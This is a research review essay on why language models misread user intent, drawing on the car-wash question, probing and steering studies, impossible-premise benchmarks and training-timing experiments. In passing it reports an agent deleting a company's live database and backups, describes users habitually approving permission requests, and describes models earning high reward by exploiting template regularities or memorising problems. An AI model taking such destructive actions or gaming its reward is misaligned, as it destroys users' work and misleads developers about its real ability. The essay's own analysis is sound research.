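When a model only writes text, reading a request too literally or inferring too much usually does little harm. If the model trims the report by 300 words, the user sees right away that this isn't enough and can explain what she needs. Excessive inference can be harder to notice. A summary looks just as finished without a caveat the model judged unimportant, and the user may send it to the director without checking.

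A more literal model is not automatically safer, because literal readings can do serious damage too. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. A program that checked for stray files would give the agent a full score, since none would be left. To avoid this mistake, the agent has to infer that the user wants to keep the files, even though the request doesn't say so.

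The earlier formula shows why stakes matter more than confidence. Suppose an agent is 98 percent sure which database the user wants to delete, and deleting the wrong one would lose 100 hours of work. The expected loss from guessing is 0.02 × 100 = 2 hours, so a 30-second question is well worth asking. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which an agent that was reportedly working on a company's test environment deleted the company's live database and backups.

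But asking every time would not solve the problem, because people stop reading the questions. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93 percent of its requests for permission. Many of those requests were surely fine, but a user who approves requests out of habit will also approve a harmful one. OpenAI likewise warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything.

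A useful training signal would therefore have to reward a question when a mistake would be serious and penalize it when the answer is obvious or hardly matters. Raters who compare single replies can do this only if they imagine what would happen next, and the simple file check gives every question the same failing score. A later section covers methods that teach models to ask. Developers can also tell a model when to ask. For Claude Opus 4.6, which might otherwise take actions that are hard to reverse, Anthropic suggests telling the model to edit local files and run tests freely, but to ask before it deletes anything, changes shared systems or posts something that other people can see.

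## When a model misses the point, did it fail to infer the intent or fail to act on it?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user posted a question he had asked four chatbots: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." All four told him to walk, which would leave the car at home. He didn't need to say that the car has to be at the car wash, because most listeners would realize this.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the car wash question ten times and required it to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose "drive" every time, 33 never did, and 15 gave mixed answers. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5 percent chose "drive". In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 still chose "walk" and 12 chose "drive".

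A wrong answer has at least two possible explanations. The model may not have inferred that the car has to go too, or it may have inferred this but still based its answer on the short distance. The first problem may call for a more capable model or more information. The second may come from training that rewarded something else, such as a confident guess, and so may call for a change in training.

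A model can also learn a fact and still fail to make the inference that depends on it. The training data for these models surely included the fact that a car wash cleans the cars people bring to it. To answer well, a model has to apply that fact to a question that seems to be about distance.

The reasons that models give only occasionally show whether they failed to infer the intent or failed to act on it. In one reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense only if the user needed to take the car into the car wash anyway, then chose "walk", so it had at least considered the requirement. Most wrong replies discussed only the distance, but the models may have represented the requirement without writing it down.

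A right answer can also mislead us about whether a model inferred the intent. Perplexity's Sonar model first chose "drive", arguing that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than a 50-meter drive. In ten further runs, it made much the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

### Can a different prompt bring out the inference?

Wunderlich concludes that the right answer isn't accessible to the 33 models that never gave it. Sonnet 4.5 was one of them, but Jo (2026) got it to answer correctly by changing only the prompt, in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. Jo changed the distance to the car wash to 100 meters and ran each version of the prompt 20 times. Some versions used STAR, a format for answering interview questions by describing the situation, task, action and result in that order.

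| Contents of the system prompt | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user and her car | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and the facts | 19 |
| All of these and further background | 20 |

One of the facts was that the user's Honda Civic was parked in her driveway. The facts helped much less than STAR, even though STAR gave the model no new information about the car. The last three rows differ by only three answers, so we can't tell much from them about what the facts and background add to STAR.

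Jo attributes the improvement to the "task" step, because the model has to write down the goal before it recommends anything. The task statement was mainly about the car ("get your car to the car wash") in all 17 right answers and about the person in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car must get there, the rest of its reply can build on that statement.

Sonnet 4.5 was therefore able to make the inference, but the experiment doesn't show that it had already done so when it answered without STAR. Writing down the task may have led the model to make the inference for the first time. Another of Jo's tests has the same problem. After the model answered wrongly, Jo asked it how the car would get washed if the user walked. With no system prompt, the model corrected itself 95 percent of the time, but the follow-up question reveals the mistake.

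Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), shows how easily other instructions can undo the improvement. With the short STAR prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 20 trials and then in 100 out of 100. When Jo placed the same STAR instructions inside the prompt of a real interview-coaching product, which was more than 60 lines long, the model got 0 of 20 right with one user profile and 6 with another.

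The longer prompt told the model to "lead with specifics", and Jo suspects that this made it commit to an answer before reasoning. In a separate manual test, a reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", then explained that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. That reply is clear evidence that the model made the inference too late to affect its first answer.

The main trials fit this explanation less well. None of the 20 replies with the first profile mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so they show no sign of a late inference. The product's prompt also limited most answers to 60 words and cast the model as a job candidate, either of which could have changed its answers. And Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the format may have contributed little to its perfect score.

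### What happens when the requirement no longer applies?

A model that always recommends driving would get the car-wash question right without inferring anything. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore compare each question with a version in which the hidden requirement doesn't apply. Someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk, for example. The measure is

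S = P(drive | car needed) − P(drive | car not needed)

A model that always says "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always says "walk" also scores 0. A model that chooses entirely based on whether the errand requires the car scores 1.

Li and colleagues first examined seven open models by varying the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. At each distance, they computed

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

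A positive s means the model favors walking. They compared s for the car wash with s for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the need for the car determined the model's answer, s would be negative for the car wash at every distance.

The two curves had similar shapes in every model. The car-wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. Six of the seven models recommended walking to a nearby car wash and did not switch to driving until the distance reached somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. Even these models leaned more toward driving when the destination was a car wash, but not enough to overcome their preference for walking short distances.

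The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving, but its curve had the same shape as the others. It got the question right because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. For a coffee shop 10 meters away, its s was only 0.9, and the car wash lowered s by about 2.5 on average, to roughly −1.6, which favors driving.

These results suggest that the requirement may affect the answer, but too weakly to decide it, which falls between failing to infer the requirement and failing to use it. But they don't prove that the models inferred the requirement, because the coffee-shop questions concern a different errand, and the word "car" may make "drive" more likely whatever the errand is.

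To reduce that problem, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit. In one pair, a couch is too heavy to carry, and changing it to a lamp removes that constraint. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the edit reversed people's preferred action. They then gave each version to ten models seven times. The table shows how often some of the models chose the option that satisfies the requirement, such as driving to the car wash.

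| Model | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly when the requirement applied, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the same option when the requirement no longer applied. All ten models made this mistake more often than they missed a real requirement. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which scenarios stayed in the test.

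Models still make the car-wash type of mistake. In a separate set of questions, 14 models averaged 61.5 percent when an object had to be present at the destination, compared with 82 to 93 percent for other kinds of requirement. The small edits confirmed that models miss this kind of requirement most often.

The results on the pairs also cast doubt on prompting as a fix. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the earlier questions by 9 points but slightly lowered its S on the pairs. S improved in only one of 12 planned comparisons between prompts. Jo's studies have no version in which walking is the right answer, so part of STAR's benefit could be a general shift toward driving. The task statements about the car suggest that such a shift doesn't explain all of the benefit.

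### Reading the intention from the activations

Comparing answers shows whether a requirement affects a model's choice, but a researcher has to look at the model's activations to find out whether it represents something that it fails to act on. Kwon did this in July 2026 for the birdhouse messages described at the start, whose senders want either recognition or criticism.

Kwon wrote messages about 60 objects. Each object appears in two messages that end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the clause before these words differs. In one message, the sender is proud of the birdhouse and doesn't usually share such things. In the other, the sender asks the model to be blunt about the birdhouse's flaws. Kwon used eight wordings of each intention and held one back each time to test the linear probe.

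In Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, the probe was right 74 percent of the time at layer 6 and 100 percent at layer 24 of 36. The control, a word classifier, was right 48 percent of the time. The probe's improvement between layers suggests that the model computes the distinction as it processes the message, rather than just passing particular words forward.

The critical messages contained a request ("be blunt") and the proud ones did not, so the probe might have been detecting requests. Kwon then tried proud messages that also made a request, such as asking the model to just celebrate. The probe still scored 90 to 100 percent in four models, while the word classifier scored 69 percent.

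The probe was also 99 percent accurate on the base versions of both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Kwon concludes that the models learn this representation in pretraining and that the instruction-tuned versions inherit it. This is some of the most direct evidence on when the ability arises, because it doesn't depend on how well a base model writes. However, the senders of these messages more or less state what they want, so the result shows that base models keep track of a stated wish until the point where they would reply, which is easier than inferring an unstated one.

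Kwon tested whether a probe could detect unstated wishes in the tuned models. The sender mentioned either that the object was a birthday present for their mother, which suggests that they want appreciation, or that it was going into their portfolio, which suggests that they want scrutiny. The probe identified the implied wish with 87 to 95 percent accuracy in six models, compared with 65 percent for the word classifier. But birthday presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probe may partly detect warmth. When Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, accuracy fell to 83 percent in one model and 63 percent in another, the latter not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

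### Do the models act on what they represent?

If a sender only wants recognition, the model should acknowledge the achievement without offering feedback. Kwon counted how often the six tuned models did this when the sender showed pride and didn't ask for criticism. The last column shows the result after steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations as it writes.

| Model | No unwanted feedback by default (%) | After steering (%) |
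|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93 | 96 |

The probe distinguished the two intentions perfectly in all six models, yet the first three often offered feedback that the sender didn't want. Qwen2.5-32B, which Kwon did not steer, avoided offering unwanted feedback 78 percent of the time. These scores come from checking replies against a list of phrases that offer feedback, and three people who judged 60 of the replies mostly agreed with the scoring.

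The sender's intention did affect the first three models' replies, but not enough to override a strong tendency to offer help. Llama 3.1 8B gave feedback in 68 percent of its replies when the sender had asked for criticism and in 43 percent when they had not, a difference of 25 points. For the two smaller Qwen models, the difference was around 40 points. Similarly, in the distance experiment, a car wash moved the models toward driving without changing most of their answers.

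Kwon used a steering test to check whether the information the probe detects can change the reply. Kwon found the direction that best separated the two intentions in a given layer's activations and added it, making the activations more like those for a message from someone who wants recognition. In Qwen2.5-3B, a half dose raised the share of replies without unwanted feedback from 65 to 82 percent, and a full dose raised it to 98 percent. A larger dose made the text incoherent.

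Strong steering in any direction might change the replies, so Kwon also tried 48 random directions of the same strength on 24 messages. The learned direction had only a slightly larger effect than the most effective random one. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering toward criticism instead of recognition changed the number of replies with feedback by 14, compared with 13 for the best random direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 16 and 15.

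Steering also reduced feedback that the sender had asked for. Among messages requesting criticism, the share of replies that gave it fell from 77 to 7 percent in one of the smaller Qwen models, from 80 to 12 percent in the other, and from 68 to 42 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering may make the model treat every sender as wanting recognition, or it may simply suppress feedback. Kwon argues against the second explanation because the steering direction barely overlaps with the direction that separates replies with feedback from those without it. This argument is only suggestive, because the feedback direction comes from a small, uneven set of replies.

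In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was already perfect at layer 24, but steering made almost no difference there and took effect at layer 28. Kwon suggests that the model represents the intention first and uses it later. Many other features may show the same delay, including ones that models do act on, so the delay alone does not explain the failure.

Telling the model what the sender wanted raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 65 to 93 percent, nearly as much as steering did. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the score to 45 percent. Kwon suspects that the model interpreted this instruction as permission to help. Because a prompt meant to reveal an ability can make the behavior worse, failure after one hint is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

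The results cover only a choice between two intentions, in mostly templated messages and models with at most 32 billion parameters. A probe trained on the templates also classified 23 freely written messages correctly, but Kwon wrote those too. With a different pair of intentions, wanting support and wanting a solution, the probe reached 71 to 86 percent accuracy, but steering worked no better than it did with random directions. The activations contained the information, but Kwon could not show that it controlled the replies.

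Withholding feedback isn't always the right response either. If someone proudly shows off a birdhouse with a nail sticking out, a good listener might mention the nail.

### Asking for the same knowledge outside the task

Researchers can't read the activations of closed models, but they can test for the relevant knowledge with a separate question. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) does this with SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand with an open funnel. The request gives the funnel's dimensions, the worker's walking speed and the cost per trip, then asks how many trips he needs. The right response is to point out that the sand would run out of the funnel.

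A model avoids the trap if it points out the problem and does not carry out the calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 12 models at 54.8 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5 percent, and MiniMax-M2.7 scored lowest at 8.8 percent. Models did worse on requests with more numbers, which supports the idea that the calculation distracts them from the premise.

These rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Wu and colleagues had a model attempt each candidate request and kept those that caused a failure. If the model spotted the trap, they rewrote the request to hide it better. They used models including Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for this, which they later tested on the finished benchmark.

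The labels for the wrong responses are more useful here than the overall rates. Another model judged whether each response never raised the problem, noticed it only after working on the numbers, or noticed it early but went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, avoided the trap in 27.1 percent of cases, and in another 44.0 percent it noticed the problem early but still did what the user asked. Those 44.0 percent look like clear cases of inferring the intent but failing to act on it.

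Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2 percent of the time after recognizing the trap, but their calculation leaves out every case in which the model recognized the trap and declined. If we include refusals that followed early recognition, GLM-5.1 complied in 44.0 / (44.0 + 27.1), or about 62 percent, of the cases in which it recognized the trap early. For Opus 4.7, the rate falls from the reported 53.1 percent to about 20 percent. Some of this compliance may also be reasonable. A reply that warns about the funnel and then works out the trips for a bucket of the same size might be what the user needs.

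To test whether the models had the necessary knowledge, Wu and colleagues went back to the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but gone ahead. In one condition, they replaced the whole story with a one-sentence statement of the problem and asked whether it was physically realistic. The models answered correctly in 90.1 to 96.5 percent of cases. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but that the task's framing suppresses it.

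That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The test included only responses that had already raised the problem, so it is unsurprising that the models recognized it again. Responses that never raised it might involve a missing inference, but the test excluded them. The short question also drew attention to the impossible premise. A model could correctly answer that funnels don't hold sand, yet fail to recall this when planning the trips.

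When the prompt kept the story and only hinted that the premise might be impossible, Claude Opus 4.6 responded correctly in 60.1 percent of the same cases, compared with 94.1 percent for the short question. The other three models did about as well with the hint as without the story. For Opus 4.6 at least, the task still made it harder for the model to act on what it knew.

Wu and colleagues also tried a general instruction to check first whether the tools and conditions could do the job. It raised GLM-5.1's avoidance rate on the whole benchmark from 25.9 to 57.4 percent and cut the share of responses that went ahead without any objection from 27.1 to 0.4 percent. With this prompt, the model nearly always noticed the problem, so most of its remaining failures came from not declining the task after noticing. Because every request in SaliTrap is impossible, the benchmark can't show whether the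 instruction would also make the model reject feasible requests.

### When an agent hasn't looked or asked

In the cases so far, the message contained enough to work out what the person needs, but an agent may have to find the relevant facts first. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 tasks in a simulated iPhone environment, where the agent could look up settings and other details before acting.

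In one task, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. The agent has to connect the AirPods, combine the two audio channels and center the balance, because the phone is sending different sound to each ear and most of the volume to the right. The user doesn't mention the channel or balance settings, but the agent can check them.

The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 percent of the tasks, meaning it met every requirement in them, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5 percent. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7 percent of a task's requirements. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so these rates are not estimates of everyday performance. GPT-5 passed 44.9 percent of the tasks, more than the newer GPT-5.1 (20.5 percent) and GPT-5.2 (33.7 percent).

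Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts that met some but not all of the requirements, focusing on cases where the agent could have found the missing information. A common problem was that agents acted without checking things such as the calendar or the current audio settings. An agent that never opens the audio settings cannot infer that the balance needs changing. Its earlier mistake was failing to realize that the settings might matter.

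In other attempts, the agent turned on the main feature but not the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. We can't tell from the records whether the agent had inferred the requirement in these cases. Letting models think for longer before acting added only about 1.5 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and nothing for most others. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions, which some might otherwise have done.

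In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) let models ask questions. They created 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five settings, such as stacking blocks or directing delivery drivers. The person in each problem has told the model only some of their goals and is mistaken about the starting situation. The model sees the stated goals, the real starting situation, the person's mistaken version of it, and the plan the person expects it to follow. It then has to name all the goals.

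This design tests inference directly because the model only has to state the goals, not act on them. In the block-stacking problems, Google's Gemma 4 26B named every goal, with no extra ones, in only 13 percent of cases with one prompt wording and 11 percent with another. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B did so in 19 and 18 percent. Neither model asked a question unless prompted to, though these prompts called for an immediate answer.

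The researchers then told the models to ask questions, and another language model answered them in the role of the person. With these answers, Gemma's scores on the block problems rose to 42 and 47 percent. Qwen's rose to only 27 and 28 percent, and on problems about planetary rovers they fell from 52 and 43 percent to 37 and 32 percent. With the first wording, the share of Qwen's answers that included goals the person did not have rose from 11 to 36 percent on average across the five settings.

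Gemma's improvement suggests that it had been missing information or failing to draw conclusions from the plan. But the simulated person sometimes listed the goals, so the model only had to copy them. The person also sometimes gave false information, which may explain part of Qwen's decline. Some wrong answers may reflect an ambiguous problem rather than poor inference, because the plan does not always determine the goals. If a plan ends with one block on top of another, the person may want them that way or may just have needed somewhere to put the block.

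### How to tell the two failures apart

None of these tests can show on its own whether a model failed to infer the intent or inferred it but didn't act on it, but several together can narrow down the explanation. Suppose a model has told a user to walk to the car wash.

1. **Check that the model had the information it needed.** The car-wash question passes this check, since common knowledge is enough. With an agent, the log will show whether it opened the relevant file or setting. If it did not, the failure lies in looking or asking, and the later steps should wait until the agent has the information.

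2. **Compare the request with a version in which the requirement doesn't apply.** The user might be going to buy a gift card. Change as few words as possible, run both versions many times and calculate S. If S is near 0, the requirement has no visible effect on the answer. A value well above 0 but below 1 means that the model responds to something about the requirement, though perhaps too weakly.

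3. **Ask about the requirement directly in a new conversation.** A neutral question would be "What does the user need to take along?", again in both versions. A model that cannot answer probably can't make the inference, and a simpler question about how car washes work will show whether it lacks the underlying knowledge. If it answers correctly, it can make the inference when asked, but it may not have done so on its own.

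4. **State the requirement in the original request.** Add that the car has to be at the car wash, and compare the result with an added remark of similar length about the car's color. If the model still says "walk", it is failing to use information that it no longer has to infer. If only the relevant sentence corrects the answer, the inference was probably missing or too weak.

5. **If the model is open, examine its activations on the original request.** Train a probe on other wordings and test whether it can distinguish the two versions just before the model replies. If it can, change the activations along that direction and see whether the answer changes. The same intervention should not stop the model from giving the right answer to other requests. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

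Only the first four steps are possible with a closed model. They can show that the model can make the inference, and that it fails to use the requirement even when the user states it. They usually can't show whether it made the inference during the original reply, unless it wrote that the car had to be there and then recommended walking anyway.

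## Which failures come from training applied before the model had the needed capability?

A developer can train a model on good responses before the model can work out why they are good. Under the missing-capability hypothesis, training then strengthens whatever simpler rule fits the examples, and the model may keep that rule even after it becomes able to infer the intent behind them.

Developers usually fine-tune a model only after pretraining, but a small model can finish pretraining without the needed ability, as the smaller OLMo 2 models did with belief tracking. Some developers also now put instructions and answers into pretraining itself, where the model may see them before it has the ability. A model may also gain an ability late, for example from reinforcement learning after instruction tuning, when it has already settled on a simpler rule.

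### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose the training examples are requests to edit a text, such as "Change 'colour' to 'color'" or "Delete the second paragraph". A model following a literal rule would make exactly the edit described, while one following an intent-based rule would make whatever edits the user's purpose requires. If nothing else in these texts depends on the edit, both rules lead to the same response.

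The literal rule and the intent-based rule lead to different edits when a user asks the model to change "12 May" to "14 May" in an invitation that ends "See you on Tuesday!" In 2026, 12 May is a Tuesday and 14 May is a Thursday. A model following the literal rule changes only the date, which then doesn't match the weekday. A model following the intent-based rule also changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday", because the user wants people to come on the right day.

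The two-writer equation for instruction tuning can show why timing might matter. Let v be the weight the model gives to the intent-based rule:

P(right response) = v × P(right | intent-based rule) + (1 − v) × P(right | literal rule)

Let r be the probability that the intent-based rule was the one that produced the right response. As before, training raises v when r is greater than v and lowers it when r is smaller.

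Suppose v starts at 0.5 and the model cannot yet infer purposes reliably. Its attempts succeed 30 percent of the time, while the literal rule succeeds 90 percent of the time. Then r = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45) = 0.25, so training lowers v. Say v has fallen to 0.05 by the time the model learns to infer purposes. Both rules now succeed 90 percent of the time on these examples, so r equals v and further training on them leaves v at 0.05. The model could correct the invitation, but it follows the literal rule 95 percent of the time. If it had been able to infer purposes from the start, v would have stayed at 0.5 on the same data.

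Training on examples like the invitation would reverse the damage. If the intent-based rule corrects the weekday 90 percent of the time and the literal rule does so 1 percent of the time, r is about 0.83 and training raises v again. The hypothesis therefore predicts a lasting problem only where later training data contain few examples on which the two rules lead to different responses.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so the effect of training too early also depends on how easily the model can succeed for the wrong reason. A model without the needed skill almost never solves a hard math problem that has one exact answer, so it earns no reward and learns little. But if the task is to say whether a remark implies yes or no, guessing earns a reward half the time. If some word in the remark predicts the answer slightly better than chance, training will strengthen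 the model's reliance on that word, and the model may learn a wrong rule about intent.

### What would confirm the hypothesis?

Three findings would together confirm that a failure came from training the model before it had the needed ability. First, the model must lack the ability before the training, even when researchers look for it with examples in the prompt or with probes. Second, training on the same data must produce the intent-based rule in a later checkpoint that has the ability. Third, teaching the early checkpoint the ability before that training must correct the failure more than an equal amount of unrelated training would.

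If the model already had the ability, it may have made the inference without using it, as several models in the previous section did. If the later checkpoint also fails, the training signal is probably the cause, as it may be when preference training makes models worse at judging when to ask questions. The repair matters because an early checkpoint differs from a later one in many ways besides the ability in question.

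### Teaching theory of mind by reinforcement learning

The evidence nearest to intent comes from two 2025 studies that trained small models on stories about what characters believe. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of questions. HiToM has template-based stories in which characters enter and leave rooms and move objects, FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM has stories designed to be difficult for models. Sarangi and Salam trained a separate model on each of the seven possible combinations of one or more sets, with a reward for each correct answer and a small one for following the required format.

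The models became much better at answering new questions like those they had trained on. Training on HiToM alone raised accuracy on HiToM from 44.4 to 82.9 percent, and training on FANToM alone raised accuracy on FANToM from 27.0 to 91.5 percent. But on OpenToM, a set of stories that Sarangi and Salam kept out of training, the original model scored 59.2 percent and the seven trained models scored between 56.9 and 61.8. Training also helped little, at best, with a different kind of question about FANToM's conversations, which asked the models to list everyone who knew a certain fact or could answer a certain question. The original model answered 43.0 percent of these correctly, and the best trained model 45.9 percent.

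HiToM's questions differ in how many beliefs they nest. A first-order question asks where Anna thinks the keys are, a second-order question asks where Ben thinks Anna thinks they are, and so on up to the fourth order. The table shows percent accuracy after training on different orders.

| Questions used in training | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
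| First order | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth order | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The model trained on the first three orders did best on the fourth, which it had not been trained on, and worst on the first. Someone who worked out each character's beliefs would find nested questions harder, as the original model generally did. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model exploited regularities in the templates that are more useful in higher-order questions, although they don't identify these regularities. Training on fourth-order questions alone nearly halved accuracy on the simplest ones.

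As in the invitation example, the models seem to have learned a rule that fits the training questions but fails elsewhere. The results do not show that a missing ability caused this. Sarangi and Salam trained models of only one size, and a more capable model might have learned the same regularities, since the reward did nothing to discourage them.

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the same 3,200 questions, some in the style of HiToM and some from ExploreToM. Accuracy rose at every size. Even the 0.5B model improved from 23.8 to 85.8 percent on fourth-order questions, which were not in the training data.

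However, models with 3 billion parameters or fewer almost stopped reasoning in writing. The 1.5B model's responses became 88 percent shorter while its accuracy on HiToM nearly doubled, from 40.7 to 79.2 percent. The 7B models' responses stayed about the same length, and one of these models explicitly tracked what each character had done and knew. GPT-4o-mini scored 30.5 percent on the fourth-order questions by itself, but when given that model's reasoning without the concluding sentence, it outscored the much larger DeepSeek-v3, which scored 58.7 percent.

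The same training led to different strategies at different sizes, as the hypothesis predicts. But the short answers weren't clearly worse. The 3B model scored 80.2 percent on ToMi, a set of belief stories that none of the models had been trained on, while the standard 7B model scored 74.0. We also can't tell from a short reply what a model computes before writing it. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers, without written reasoning, matched or beat reinforcement learning in most comparisons. Lu and colleagues suspect that models can solve these benchmarks without working through the characters' beliefs.

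The gains apparently carry over to stories similar to the training data but not to less similar ones, which would explain why the two studies seem to disagree about generalization. ToMi's stories about moved objects resemble HiToM's. OpenToM has longer, more natural stories and also asks other kinds of questions, such as how full a character believes a container to be. Neither study trained models to interpret remarks or requests, so their relevance to speaker intent depends on how much interpreting these has in common with tracking beliefs.

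### Preference training in small and large models

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the same kind of post-training can hurt small models and help large ones. They applied RLHF to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowd workers talked with a model and compared two replies at each step. Those asking for help chose the more helpful reply, and those trying to provoke harmful behavior chose the more harmful one, so that training could discourage it. The researchers then tested the trained models on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense.

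Without examples in the prompt, RLHF made the small models perform worse, a loss that Bai and colleagues call an alignment tax, but it improved the 13B and 52B models. With examples in the prompt, the larger models did about as well as before RLHF. This suggests that RLHF made their abilities easier to use but added few new ones. Bai and colleagues warn that conclusions drawn only from small models could be wrong for large ones.

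A small model that cannot tell why a person preferred one reply may learn something cruder, such as a preferred tone, and get worse at other skills. But none of the seven benchmarks tests intent, and Bai and colleagues mention the simpler explanation that larger models forget less when they learn something new.

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) compared language models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. All were trained on the same human feedback. In one question, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the model must say who was uncomfortable using the phone. The story gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. Ganguli and colleagues then added a request for an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes, but they didn't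 define bias, so the model had to work out what they meant.

Models with about 22 billion parameters or more could reduce their bias when asked. Asking the 175B model to do so and prompting it to reason first lowered its bias score by 84 percent. Ganguli and colleagues believe that models of this size have learned to follow instructions and to understand concepts such as discrimination, and can combine the two abilities. This is close to the missing-capability hypothesis, because the same feedback had different results depending on what a model could already do. However, the researchers did not measure the two abilities separately.

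The later paper *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) questions the size threshold, as its title indicates. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) questions the ability itself, concluding that models lack moral sensitivity and cannot use outside feedback effectively when they correct themselves.

All these comparisons use model size as a proxy for capability. But a larger model also has more room to learn new things without losing what it already learned. Comparing checkpoints of a single model removes this difference because they are all the same size.

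### Training successive checkpoints on other tasks

Researchers have made such comparisons for ordinary language tasks and mathematics. For intent, the results are only an analogy.

In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a predecessor of OLMo 2. On some tasks, such as summarizing a news article or judging whether one sentence entails another, the model's score before fine-tuning stayed flat throughout pretraining, even with examples in the prompt. But after the same fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones, until the benefit leveled off at around 424,000 pretraining steps. Pretraining had evidently improved something that the scores before fine-tuning didn't reflect, so a flat score is weak evidence that an ability is missing.

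Fine-tuning also helped most on the tasks where the base model had shown no ability. This fits poorly with the hypothesis, because a model can fail a task completely and still learn it well from examples. Early checkpoints did learn more narrowly in one respect. They needed test questions in the same format as the fine-tuning examples, whereas later checkpoints could also do the task when Sun and Dredze phrased it as an instruction.

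In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) did the same with reinforcement learning. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and trained its checkpoints on grade-school math problems. Reinforcement learning already raised accuracy from about 2 to 18 percent at the checkpoint after 4 billion tokens.

But at that checkpoint, success depended on the random seed. Two runs that differed only in their seed earned almost identical rewards on the training problems, but only one improved considerably on held-out problems. The other hardly improved, earning little there beyond the small reward for formatting its answers correctly. Such failures no longer appeared from the checkpoint at 10 billion tokens onward.

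This is the clearest case here of the same training failing on an early checkpoint and working on a later one. The unlucky run may have memorized its training problems, since it went through them ten times. It earned high reward despite the failure, so a developer who watched only the reward would have considered both runs successful. However, Bansal and colleagues did not resume pretraining, so their experiment can't show whether the bad solution would have persisted as the model became more capable.

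### Supplying the missing piece first

Reinforcement learning helped the same 1B model less on harder competition problems. Bansal and colleagues tried a model with four times as many parameters, which started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning. When they instead added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the 1B model's pretraining, the gain increased substantially. The 1B model seems to have been limited by its pretraining data rather than its size.

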